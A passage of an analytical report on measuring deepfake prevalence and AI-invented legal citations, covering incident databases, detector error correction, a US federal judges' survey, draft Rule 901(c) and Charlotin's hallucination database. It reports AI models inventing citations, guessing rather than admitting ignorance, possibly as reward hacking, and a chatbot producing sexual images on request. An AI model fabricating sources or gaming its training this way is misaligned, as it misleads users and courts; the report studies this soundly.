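| 2025 | 346 or 362 | 970 | 1,567 |
| 2026 | 467 added from February to mid-November, some of them older events | 809 to September | 821 to June |

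Surfshark's merged total for 2025 is smaller than the total from one of its three sources, which shows how much the count depends on the rules for inclusion. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a weapon of mass manipulation* reports that the detection company IdentifAI analysed 10,000 deepfake incidents from 2020 to 2026, four times Surfshark's figure for almost the same years.

Growth in Surfshark's series is also slowing. Compared with the same quarters of 2025, incidents rose by 47% in the first quarter of 2026, 23% in the second and 3% in the third. Journalists may have tired of the subject, since a fake celebrity advertisement was news in 2023 and hardly is now. Because press attention can hide a rise in fakes as well as exaggerate one, the slowdown doesn't show that their number has nearly stopped rising, especially as the tools have kept improving.

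Incident counts are also a poor measure of the number of fakes, because one incident can be a single forged receipt or a chatbot that produces sexual images on request for weeks. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that Resemble AI linked the attacks, all from the first half of 2026, to about 3.46 million files. Of the files it could trace to a tool, 87% came from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

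### What stays out of the news

Resemble AI found only 15 publicly reported corporate deepfake frauds in the first half of 2026, and 14 of them were each reported by only one outlet. The company suggests that businesses keep quiet to avoid attracting regulators, worrying investors and damaging their reputations. This guess is plausible, though the company benefits if people believe in hidden fraud. Of the unique incidents it recorded in 2025, 81% were also reported by only one outlet each, so one editor's decision often determined whether an incident was counted.

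Insurance fakes are even less likely to reach these databases. An adjuster who spots a fake photo of a dented car rejects the claim, and nobody tells the press. If the fake succeeds, the insurer doesn't know there is anything to report. Fakes in court are slightly more likely to be recorded because judges write opinions, though most exhibits are never discussed in one. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the publicly reported incidents in these collections are likely a small fraction of the total.

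Incident databases also include items that may not be AI fakes. Most of the titles in the AI Incident Database that describe fakes use words like "purportedly" or "reportedly", because nobody has proved that AI made the picture. Some of those items may be conventional fakes, and a few may be real.

The absence of forged insurance photos from the databases is almost no evidence that such photos are rare. The rise in deepfake scams also doesn't show that forged court exhibits are increasing, because scammers and people who forge exhibits face very different risks.

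### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Better checking can raise the detected count even when the number of fakes stays the same. If checkers catch 10% of 1,000 fakes one year and 30% of 1,000 the next, the count rises from 100 to 300. An insurer that runs every claim photo through the same detector can get a better estimate than the raw count by correcting for the detector's mistakes.

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of genuine items that it leaves alone. The flagged items are the fakes it caught plus its false alarms:

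flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the standard formula, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 claim photos, a detector flags 300, or 3%. If it catches 80% of fakes (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 98% of genuine photos (its specificity), the estimated share of fakes is (3% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or about 1.3%. That means about 128 photos are fake, and the detector catches 103 of them. The other 197 flagged photos are genuine, so an insurer that accused everyone the software flagged would be wrong about two times in three.

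When fakes are rare, the estimated share of fakes depends mostly on how often the detector wrongly flags genuine photos. If specificity is 97% instead of 98%, the estimate falls from 1.3% to zero, because 3% of 10,000 genuine photos is 300, so false alarms alone explain every flag. At 99%, the estimate is about 2.5%. Sensitivity matters less. Lowering it from 80% to 60%, with specificity at 98%, raises the estimate only from 1.3% to 1.7%.

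Few users could know that rate precisely enough. An insurer might test its detector on 1,000 photos known to be genuine and find 20 false alarms, a specificity of 98%. Because of sampling error, the true specificity could be from about 97% to 99%, so the prevalence could be from near zero to about 2.5%. Measuring specificity more precisely would take many thousands of known genuine photos, and they would have to resemble those in real claims, with the same cheap phones, poor light and heavy compression.

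Vendors usually publish a single accuracy figure, which combines missed fakes and false alarms. Resemble AI reports that its DETECT-World system is 95.8% accurate on images and 98.2% on video, based on internal tests that have not yet been validated externally. If the image figure held for both real and fake pictures, and 1% of an insurer's photos were fake, the system would flag about 5% of the photos, and four in five of those flags would be wrong.

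### How well people and software recognise fakes

People do much worse. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements of real and AI-made images by more than 12,500 people worldwide in an online quiz. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. That is a problem for insurers, because photos of flooded streets and damaged roofs are more like landscapes than portraits.

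Someone who correctly identified 62% of real pictures and 62% of fakes would flag 38% of the photos in a file with no fakes. If 1% of the photos were fake, the share flagged would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. A survey asking adjusters how many fake photos they have seen is therefore close to worthless if they judged by eye. Adjusters can also check other things, such as whether it rained that day, which the quiz did not test.

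Cloned voices are about as hard to detect. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-made only about 60% of the time. The broadest evidence on video is *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024), which combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 57% on video and about 56% across all media.

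Software does better in the laboratory, but its advantage shrinks outside it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online or that users had sent to a detection service in 2024. Each detector's score measured how reliably it ranked fakes as more suspicious than genuine items. Leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts, so the quiz results for ordinary people are a poor guide to what a trained examiner with time can do.

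All of these tests used fakes from 2024 or earlier, and the Community Notes study of X found that detectors got steadily worse as generators improved. A prevalence estimate that ignores this decline will show a false trend. Suppose the true rate stays at 1.3% while sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, but the insurer keeps using 80% in its formula. Its estimate would drop to about 0.95%, and it would report that fake photos had fallen by a quarter.

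## Court reports and a survey of judges on fabricated exhibits

Courts do not keep a tally of fake exhibits. Erica Yew, a judge in Santa Clara County, California, told NBC News that she knew of no place where courts could record the ones they found and thought AI fakes were far more common than public reports suggest. The closest thing to a count is a survey of US federal judges, done because a committee could not decide whether deepfakes needed a new rule.

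The committee drafts changes to the rules on what evidence federal courts may admit. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* reports that at the committee's November 2025 meeting, several judges wanted to know more about the problem before proposing anything, and the chair, Judge Jesse Furman, suggested a survey. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research arm, ran it in the second half of January 2026. The results are in the papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its next meeting, in May.

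### Fifteen judges out of 931

The Center asked every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, and the judges of two specialist courts, whether any litigants in their cases had challenged a video, photograph or audio item as a deepfake. It counted only images, video and audio made with AI as deepfakes. Of the 931 judges who replied, 15 said yes, 914 said no and two skipped the question.

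| Judges | Response rate | Answered the question | Had met a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| District | 42% | 447 | 6 |
| Magistrate | 46% | 299 | 7 |
| Bankruptcy | 55% | 173 | 2 |
| Court of International Trade | 42% | 5 | 0 |
| Court of Federal Claims | 22% | 5 | 0 |
| All | 45% | 929 | 15 |

Ten of the 15 judges had encountered one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had encountered two, and four had encountered three or four. The total is between 24 and 28 challenges in two years, or roughly one for every 70 years of a judge's service. If the judges who did not reply saw challenges at the same rate, about 33 federal judges have seen one. The real number could be lower, since judges who had seen a deepfake challenge had more reason to respond.

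The count covers challenges to evidence, so it would include a genuine recording wrongly called a deepfake and miss a fake that nobody questioned. The Center's researchers could identify only four of the cases, and just one involved a proven fake. In a New York dispute involving a law firm, the expert report alleging AI manipulation arrived too late for the court to rule on its merits. In an Illinois trial, the argument was about whether a party could show the jury a zoomed-in clip of a video already admitted as evidence, which has nothing to do with deepfakes. Another judge gave a case number, but the researchers found no dispute about evidence on the docket. The proven fake was in *United States v. Hernandez*, a Texas case.

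The court documents for the New York dispute date from 2023 and those for the Illinois dispute from 2022, before the two years that the Center asked about. Some judges therefore seem to have defined "deepfake challenge" broadly and included disputes from before that period.

The Center also did not ask about documents, so the survey would not count a forged lease, invoice or medical report, all of which are very easy to make with software. It did not survey state judges, who hear nearly all divorce and custody cases. It gave no figure for earlier years, so the survey cannot show whether challenges are rising.

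Even so, the number is very low given how many recordings courts handle. Digital Watch's *Report calls for new regulations as AI deepfakes threaten legal evidence* cites a University of Colorado Boulder report that more than 80% of cases involve video. If the share in federal courts is close to that, litigants almost never called a recording an AI fake, even though the accusation is easy to make.

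### The *Mendones* videos

The clearest proven AI fake comes from *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute in which plaintiffs without a lawyer filed deepfake videos of a real witness. The fakes were easier for Judge Victoria Kolakowski to recognise because another exhibit was a genuine video of the same woman.

Kolakowski compared two suspect videos with the genuine one and found differences in accent, rhythm, volume, word choice and gestures. In the suspect videos, the woman spoke in a monotone, did not pause where a speaker normally would, and moved her mouth out of time with the words. According to NBC News, the file data showed that an iPhone 6 had recorded one of the videos, but the plaintiffs' account required features that Apple did not introduce until the iPhone 15.

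Another exhibit, a picture from a doorbell camera, showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. Kolakowski concluded that someone had stitched him into the photograph. Ordinary editing software can do that, so the case may have included a conventional fake as well as AI ones.

She then ended the plaintiffs' case, the most severe sanction a judge can impose on a claim, though she could have thrown out the videos and let the rest go ahead. She reasoned that the plaintiffs had badly abused the trust of the court and the defendants, that the penalty was proportionate to the harm, and that it would show the public that the court would not tolerate deepfakes offered as evidence.

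Kolakowski remained suspicious of the plaintiffs' other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to find out whether they were authentic. Even in this one case, then, some fakes may have gone undetected. Free software would not have helped her much. The news-rating company NewsGuard tested three leading chatbots on videos made with OpenAI's Sora, after removing the watermarks. The chatbots failed to identify the videos as AI-made between 78% and 95% of the time, according to results reprinted in the committee's papers. Newer models may do better.

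Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, thought the *Mendones* video looked like one of the worst deepfakes ever. The case is good evidence that a judge can catch a poor fake when there is a genuine recording to compare it with, but it doesn't show whether judges can catch better ones. CivAI's more convincing remakes of the same videos suggest that a similar plaintiff today would leave fewer clues.

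### The informant in *Hernandez*

The Texas case is more worrying because a grand jury indicted an innocent person as a result of false audiovisual evidence that an informant gave the US government. Prosecutors later asked the court to dismiss the charges, but the docket doesn't include their reasons. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. The details came out in open court only at the sentencing hearing on January 21, 2026, when nobody disputed any longer that the evidence was false.

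It is unknown whether AI made the fabricated evidence in *Hernandez*. The judge mentioned the case in reply to a question about deepfakes, which the Center had defined as AI-made, and the minutes of the committee's May meeting refer to a "deepfake issue" in it. This is weak evidence of AI use, since another judge answered the same question with an argument about a zoomed-in clip. The Center's researchers, who looked up the case, wrote only of "false" and "falsified" evidence. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, notes that nobody has established that generative AI produced it, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination caught it. *Hernandez* is a proven case of fabricated evidence but should not be counted as an AI fake.

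The incident also shows how easily a search of court records can miss a serious forgery. No judge ruled on whether the evidence was authentic, and the docket of the innocent person's case would show only charges and then a dismissal. The committee learned of the fake only because one judge mentioned it in a survey.

### State courts, family courts and other countries

For the May meeting, Capra collected seven recent state and federal rulings on deepfakes. Only Judge Kolakowski found that an exhibit was fake. In five of the other rulings, a party called a recording fake, and the court either rejected the claim or resolved the matter on other grounds.

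The remaining ruling, *Matter of M.S.*, came from New York's highest court in February 2026. In a family court case, one side offered videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The judges held, four to three, that nobody had properly authenticated them. The majority thought it proved little that the room in the videos matched the real one, because most fabricated videos build on real footage of real places. They also pointed to the technical skills of a party who had held the videos. The court did not find that the videos were fake, so the case cannot be counted as a confirmed fabrication. If they were genuine, the existence of deepfakes led the court to exclude important evidence.

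Judges expect more fakes in family disputes than anywhere else. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that his wife could use free or cheap software to fake a threatening message in his voice and take it to any courthouse in the country. "The judge will sign that restraining order," he said. Yew worries about doctored deeds and fabricated phone messages. Stoney Hiljus, a Minnesota judge who chairs his state courts' AI committee, hears from colleagues who think they might be seeing AI-made evidence but do not know how to approach it. None of the three described a proven case, and a recording that a judge suspected but never tested could just as easily be genuine.

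The evidence from Canada is similar. The Canadian Judicial Council issued updated guidelines on AI and digital evidence in October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). According to the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the guidelines create no new law, and judges should apply the existing tests to both fake evidence and false claims of fakery. One of the two Ontario decisions cited in the guidelines, *R. v. Medow*, concerns unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage, so it is not an example of a fake. Lawyers in Canada expect to see more deepfake evidence (Mach, 2026, *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*), but this is a forecast rather than a count.

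Forensic examiners, who receive suspicious files from lawyers, have mostly spoken publicly about what could happen. Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) quotes warnings that there are too few analysts to check for AI fakes, and gives hypothetical examples, such as a divorcing parent who edits the background of a photo to make a child look unsafe. Lars Daniel, who has examined digital evidence for more than 16 years, wrote in Forbes that examining the phone or computer a file came from is the only method that consistently works. For example, a threatening message shown in a screenshot should also appear in the phone's message database. Daniel concedes that someone could photograph an AI image on a screen, and the phone would record it as a new photo. He doesn't say how many fakes he has found.

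### What draft Rule 901(c) would require

A party offering an exhibit in a US federal court has to show only that a reasonable juror could find it authentic. The judge does not have to believe it is authentic, and the jury makes the final decision. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 Virginia case, the defendant claimed that a recording of a phone call was a deepfake. The court accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. Capra objected that cloned voices can fool people who know the real voice, and the voice-clone experiments described earlier support him.

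Draft Rule 901(c) would change this in two steps. A party claiming that generative AI fabricated an exhibit, in whole or in part, would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it did, the side offering the exhibit would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

Suppose a judge has heard both sides on a disputed recording and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is authentic, but accepts that a reasonable juror could find it authentic. Today the jury would hear the recording. Under the draft, the judge would have to exclude it if the opponent had produced real evidence of fabrication. In that case, testimony from a witness who recognised the voice would usually no longer be enough to get the recording admitted. The existing test would still apply where nobody has serious grounds for doubt.

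The challenger would also have to give the other side reasonable notice, so that both could prepare before the trial. The rule would cover exhibits that normally need no proof of authenticity, such as newspapers. If the judge admitted the exhibit, the challenger could still show the jury evidence that it was fake.

Of the surveyed federal judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing before looking into one. Among the 17 who answered the same question about challenges they had faced, eight had required a showing and nine had not. Some of those nine may have seen no need for one because the challenge was obviously well founded or obviously baseless.

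The test's weak point is what would count as evidence of fabrication. At the May meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could show that an exhibit was fake if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra answered that there would be other signs, such as where on a device the file came from. Furman worried instead that the test would be too easy to meet, since a defendant could probably do so just by swearing that he was not the person in the video.

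Both could be right, depending on what the fake shows. Someone who appears in a video knows whether the events happened and can swear to it, but a company facing a fake video of an accident that none of its staff saw would have to find a technical flaw or get access to the recording device. The draft would therefore protect people much better against fakes of themselves than against fakes of events they did not witness.

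### Why the committee decided to wait

Capra wanted to publish the draft for comment in May. Federal rules take so long to make that even a draft published that summer could not have taken effect before December 1, 2028. If deepfakes still hadn't reached the courts in large numbers after a year of comments, the committee could withdraw the draft. The federal public defender on the committee agreed and said the problem was coming. Furman did not press for a vote, but he thought AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are so easy to make, so hard to detect and so powerful when a jury sees or hears them.

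The Justice Department opposed publication. Shapiro argued that courts have handled edited photos for years, and that a special rule might encourage more people to call evidence fake, delaying trials and forcing the government to hire experts. One member said that offering a deepfake as evidence is already a crime, which is a considerable deterrent, and wanted to wait for real examples to base a rule on. Another said forgeries had always been hard to detect and judges had plenty of practice with them. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee's parent body, asked why a new test should apply only to fakes made with generative AI. Capra replied that other fakes are easier to spot, and that extending the rule to all of them would disturb settled law, for instance on evidence from social media.

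Some scholars also doubt that a rule is needed. The law professor Ed Cheng argues that once fakes are common, jurors will trust recordings less and rely more on the witness who presents them. Such jurors would resemble the arbiter in Emons and Fluet's model, who knows how easy falsification is and allows for it. Capra replied that jurors would be fooled for a long time before they adjusted, and would then distrust genuine and fake recordings alike. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools they needed, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so.

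In the survey, 55% of judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge wanted the rules amended, compared with five of the 15 who had. The problem may seem more manageable to judges who have dealt with it, but with only 15 such judges, the difference could be due to chance.

The advisory committee did not vote. Furman (2026) told its parent committee in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that an amendment was not warranted "at least for now" because courts had rarely had to deal with possible deepfakes, and he cited the 15 judges. The advisory committee would keep improving the draft so that it could move quickly if the situation changed.

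Counting challenges was the right measure for that decision. Rule 901(c) applies only when someone challenges an exhibit, so if challenges are rare, judges have little use for the rule, however many fakes go unnoticed. The decision is therefore not a finding that fakes are rare.

The committee also arranged for technical experts and trial lawyers to advise it in the autumn. The October symposium was to consider whether the rule was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by LCJ, a group that speaks for companies and defence lawyers. On October 15, OpenAI told the judiciary that there may never be a scientific way to tell AI material from real material, even as the technology improves, according to 台灣大紀元's *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026). Meta also warned of the difficulty, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI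 Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) notes that courts had still reported few cases.

The meeting does not seem to have produced a rule so far. Five days after OpenAI's statement, Brinsa still called Rule 901(c) a working draft. The committee knew in May that waiting would delay the rule by another year, so the earliest it could take effect is now presumably December 2029. If OpenAI is right, no test of the file itself would settle whether a recording is genuine, so a judge applying the rule by then would have to rely on the recording's history, such as who made it, on what device and who has kept it since.

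### Deterred, or undetected?

One of two obvious explanations for so few proven fakes in court is that the penalties deter forgers. In the theoretical lawsuit described earlier, the forger would lose money on average even if the fake cost nothing, and real courts add penalties that the example left out. The *Mendones* plaintiffs lost their whole case, and the *Hernandez* informant was convicted of a crime. A lawyer who knowingly offers a fake can also lose the right to practise.

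Neither of the proven fakes came from a lawyer, which fits this explanation. The plaintiffs in *Mendones* represented themselves and Hernandez was an informant, so none of them had a law licence to lose. But two cases are very few, and amateurs may just be easier to catch. A lawyer may also unknowingly pass on a client's fake, in which case the only deterrent is the client's fear of being caught.

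The other explanation is that good fakes go unnoticed. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier argue that the evidence rules tacitly assume that judges and juries can tell genuine from synthetic media, or at least notice when they can't. The experiments on human detection described earlier suggest that this assumption is wrong.

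But unlike those experiments, a court has an opposing party who can object to an exhibit. A woman who appears in a fake video knows that she never said those words. She may be unable to prove it, but she can object, and the Center counted objections whether or not anyone proved them. If many undetectable fakes of people had reached federal courts, they should therefore have produced many challenges. The survey, answered by almost half of all federal trial judges, found between 24 and 28 in two years, which is fairly strong evidence that this had not happened by the end of 2025.

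The number of fakes that went unchallenged depends on how often the other side objects. If all 26 challenges concerned actual fakes and opponents object to nine fakes in ten, there were about 29 fakes in these judges' courts over the two years. If they object to only one in ten, there were about 260, or roughly one for every three or four judges. At least some of the challenges apparently concerned genuine evidence, which would make both figures too high.

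The check works badly in some settings. A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side, so nobody who knew the truth was there to object when the false evidence in *Hernandez* led to an indictment. A judge can sign a temporary restraining order before hearing from the person it restrains, which makes Schlegel's example plausible. Opponents also have little basis to object to a fake that shows a damaged wall or a wet floor they never saw. And most civil cases settle, so a fake could increase a settlement without a judge seeing it.

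The survey doesn't cover most of these weak spots, which are in state courts, in negotiations, or in hearings where one side has no lawyer. The Justice Department has been preparing a survey that would cover some of them by asking administrative law judges, who decide disputes such as claims for disability and veterans' benefits, how often they see fabricated evidence of any kind. Kira Antell, a department official, told the committee in May that claimants might use AI to create false reports or test results, or might just use Microsoft Word, and that the survey would ask whether the method matters to the judges. Unlike the Center's question, the department's survey would cover documents and conventional fakes. The department hoped to have results in September 2026.

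## Counts of court filings with citations invented by AI

By November 23, 2026, courts around the world had written 2,334 decisions about AI errors in legal papers, mostly invented citations, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The count comes from a database that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was. The survey of federal judges found at most 28 challenges to recordings, but it covered a shorter period of two years.

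Most invented citations are careless mistakes rather than fabricated evidence. But they are better counted than any other kind of false material in court, and the count shows what a real AI-driven rise looks like.

### Which decisions qualify

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on material an AI model made up. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He doesn't claim to track all fake citations, and the list omits any that judges miss or never mention in writing.

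Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. For each decision he records the court, the date, the type of person who used AI, the tool and the outcome. He sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated law, and notes whether each concerns case law, a legal rule, or "exhibits or submissions".

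The AI tool is usually unknown. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 587 US entries involving lawyers and found that Charlotin had marked the tool "Implied" in 321 and "Unidentified" in 145. He recorded a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587, and many of the others ended in a warning.

### Growth, then a fall in 2026

The first widely publicised case was in 2023. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) suspected then that the publicity would put lawyers on their guard, but later called that assumption naive. Charlotin told MPR News (2025) that there were very few cases before April 2025, and that new ones had since been "popping up every day". That December, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported about 712 decisions, some 90% of them written that year. By spring 2026, Charlotin had seen ten cases from ten courts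 in a single day, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and ComplexDiscovery reported the total that June and September.

| Date | Cases listed | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| July 10, 2025 | 206 | MPR News |
| December 2025 | About 712 | Bloomberg Government |
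| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* |
| September 7, 2026 | 2,022 | ComplexDiscovery |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Charlotin's count of cases with citations invented by AI grew twentyfold in 18 months. Charlotin added about five cases a day from mid-May to early October 2026, and about three and a half a day after that.

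The slowdown is clearer by date of ruling. The database has 462 decisions from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth by late November. Some of the fall will disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. About 940 of his entries now date from before 2026, but he had found only about 712 in December 2025, and decisions from the last weeks of that month can't account for the whole difference.

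Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. People still use AI for legal work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI on the job in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

But models did not improve steadily before 2026. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They gave the models 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of them. The best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. None of the eight models dates from 2026, so the test can't confirm or refute Charlotin's explanation.

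The errors may also be getting harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a US appeals court as saying in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database in October involved a real source that didn't support the point it was cited for. Anyone with access to a legal database can quickly find out that a case doesn't exist, but they have to read a real case to see that it doesn't support an argument. If errors are shifting this way, courts will catch a smaller share, and the number of decisions could fall faster than the number of errors.

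### How an invented case reaches a judge

The process usually starts when someone asks a chatbot for a legal document. The chatbot writes by choosing likely next words, and in a legal argument a citation is often the likely thing to come next. American citations follow a fixed pattern of party names, volume, series, page and year, which a model can reproduce without having any case in mind. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at page 348 of volume 995 of a real series. That page exists, but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

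A more cautious model would leave the gap or answer "I don't know." Demir, following earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, explains that developers usually score models on accuracy, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that sometimes answers "I don't know." Demir gave six chatbots passages from court opinions and asked them to pick the correct description of a cited case. When every description was wrong, the chatbots still picked one between 38% and 86% of the time instead of choosing "none of these."

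Asking AI for citations seems to make it invent more of them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested raw language models, and the versions that developers had trained to answer users, on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The raw models invented citations 4.8% of the time and the trained ones 56.7%. Explicitly requesting citations sharply raised the rate in the trained models but not in the raw ones. These rates are far higher than a typical user would see, because a third of the questions had no correct answer and another third concerned obscure works. Naboulsi suspects that training rewards answers that merely look well sourced, but concedes that the models may just be following instructions. Either explanation would apply to legal briefs, since anyone who asks for a brief is in effect asking for citations.

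Tools that search real case law before answering reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research products still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Some users may not realise they are relying on a chatbot. A senior British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The citation apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a November 2026 Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

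Next, the person filing the document has to miss the error. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells AI tools to lawyers, describes a brief with 19 citations of which only the fourteenth is fake. A lawyer who finds the first few accurate starts to trust the rest. Many people without a lawyer can't check citations at all because the main legal databases charge for access. Courts have also noted that people without a lawyer often don't know AI can make up cases.

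There are also more citations to check. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied complaints that people without a lawyer had written from scratch. Those that a detector flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.98 in complaints from before ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite lesser-known cases than GPT-3.5 did, which makes each citation harder to verify.

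After that, only the opponent and the judge can catch the fake citation. If neither does, it may influence the ruling, and it will not appear in Charlotin's database.

### Carelessness, cover-ups and exhibits

An invented case is a poor way to cheat on purpose, because the opponent can look it up and a lawyer who is caught can lose money, clients or a licence. A librarian who has been reading the court decisions for UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes mostly sad stories of bad choices compounding, with only a few wilful cases. Sometimes the filer was barely careless. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case that came from the research service Bloomberg Law, and the judge considered it an honest mistake and refused to punish it.

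Deception tends to come after somebody questions the citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, they stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. The copies come much closer to fabricated evidence than the original citations, because the lawyers offered them as real court records after others had raised doubts.

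Other lawyers have hidden the mistake instead of defending it. In Colorado, a lawyer found the fake cases before a hearing, said nothing to the court and falsely blamed an intern. In Oregon, the lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that relied on them. The judge called it a cover-up, and the financial penalties totaled $110,204, the largest Vaquill found for US lawyers.

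The category closest to fabricated evidence is Charlotin's label for fabricated "exhibits or submissions", which appears to be rare. Of 50 entries that Charlotin dated January 9 to 23, 2026, 47 involved fabricated case law and only one had the exhibits label. In that case, *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, in Maryland federal court, a lawyer's filing also included a fabricated case and four misrepresented exhibits or submissions. The sample is too small to project onto the whole database, because it is statistically compatible with anything from a couple of such entries to about 250. Vaquill and Stanford's Riana Pfefferkorn both analysed the downloadable file, but neither counted this label separately.

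The label doesn't necessarily mean a forged exhibit. In the earliest known example, from April 2023, a Brazilian lawyer asked to join an election case and attached a fable co-written with ChatGPT. The court imposed a fine of 2,604 reais for bad-faith litigation, but nobody could have mistaken the fable for a record of real events. A Maine mortgage case from June 2023 has the related label "misrepresented exhibits or submissions" and also involved two fabricated cases. The court dismissed the self-represented plaintiff's complaint and ordered the plaintiff to pay legal fees. Counting these labels by year would therefore not give the number of fake exhibits unless someone read each decision.

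### Who files them

By Vaquill's count, people representing themselves accounted for 885, or 59%, of the 1,492 US entries in October 2026, and 587 entries involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The British pattern is similar. The barrister Matthew Lee attributes 64% of the entries in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) to people representing themselves, including some lawyers, and 18% to lawyers and their firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and had expected better technology to solve the problem by now. His list is looser than Charlotin's because it includes suspected and disputed errors.

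The most detailed analysis of the lawyers involved is Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, which covers 114 US cases up to October 2025. About 90% of the law firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of cases and the defence in 31%. A tool was named in only 34 cases, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. Since nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs small firms file, the 90% figure doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless. Large firms may use better tools, or have more staff to catch mistakes before filing.

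The number of people representing themselves has also grown. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people represented themselves in 16.8% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, in the 2025 financial year, compared with a long-term average of 11%. The increase was concentrated in types of case that depend on formulaic documents. If AI is encouraging people to sue, some of the rise in invented citations comes from lawsuits that would not otherwise exist.

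### Why better detection can't explain the whole rise

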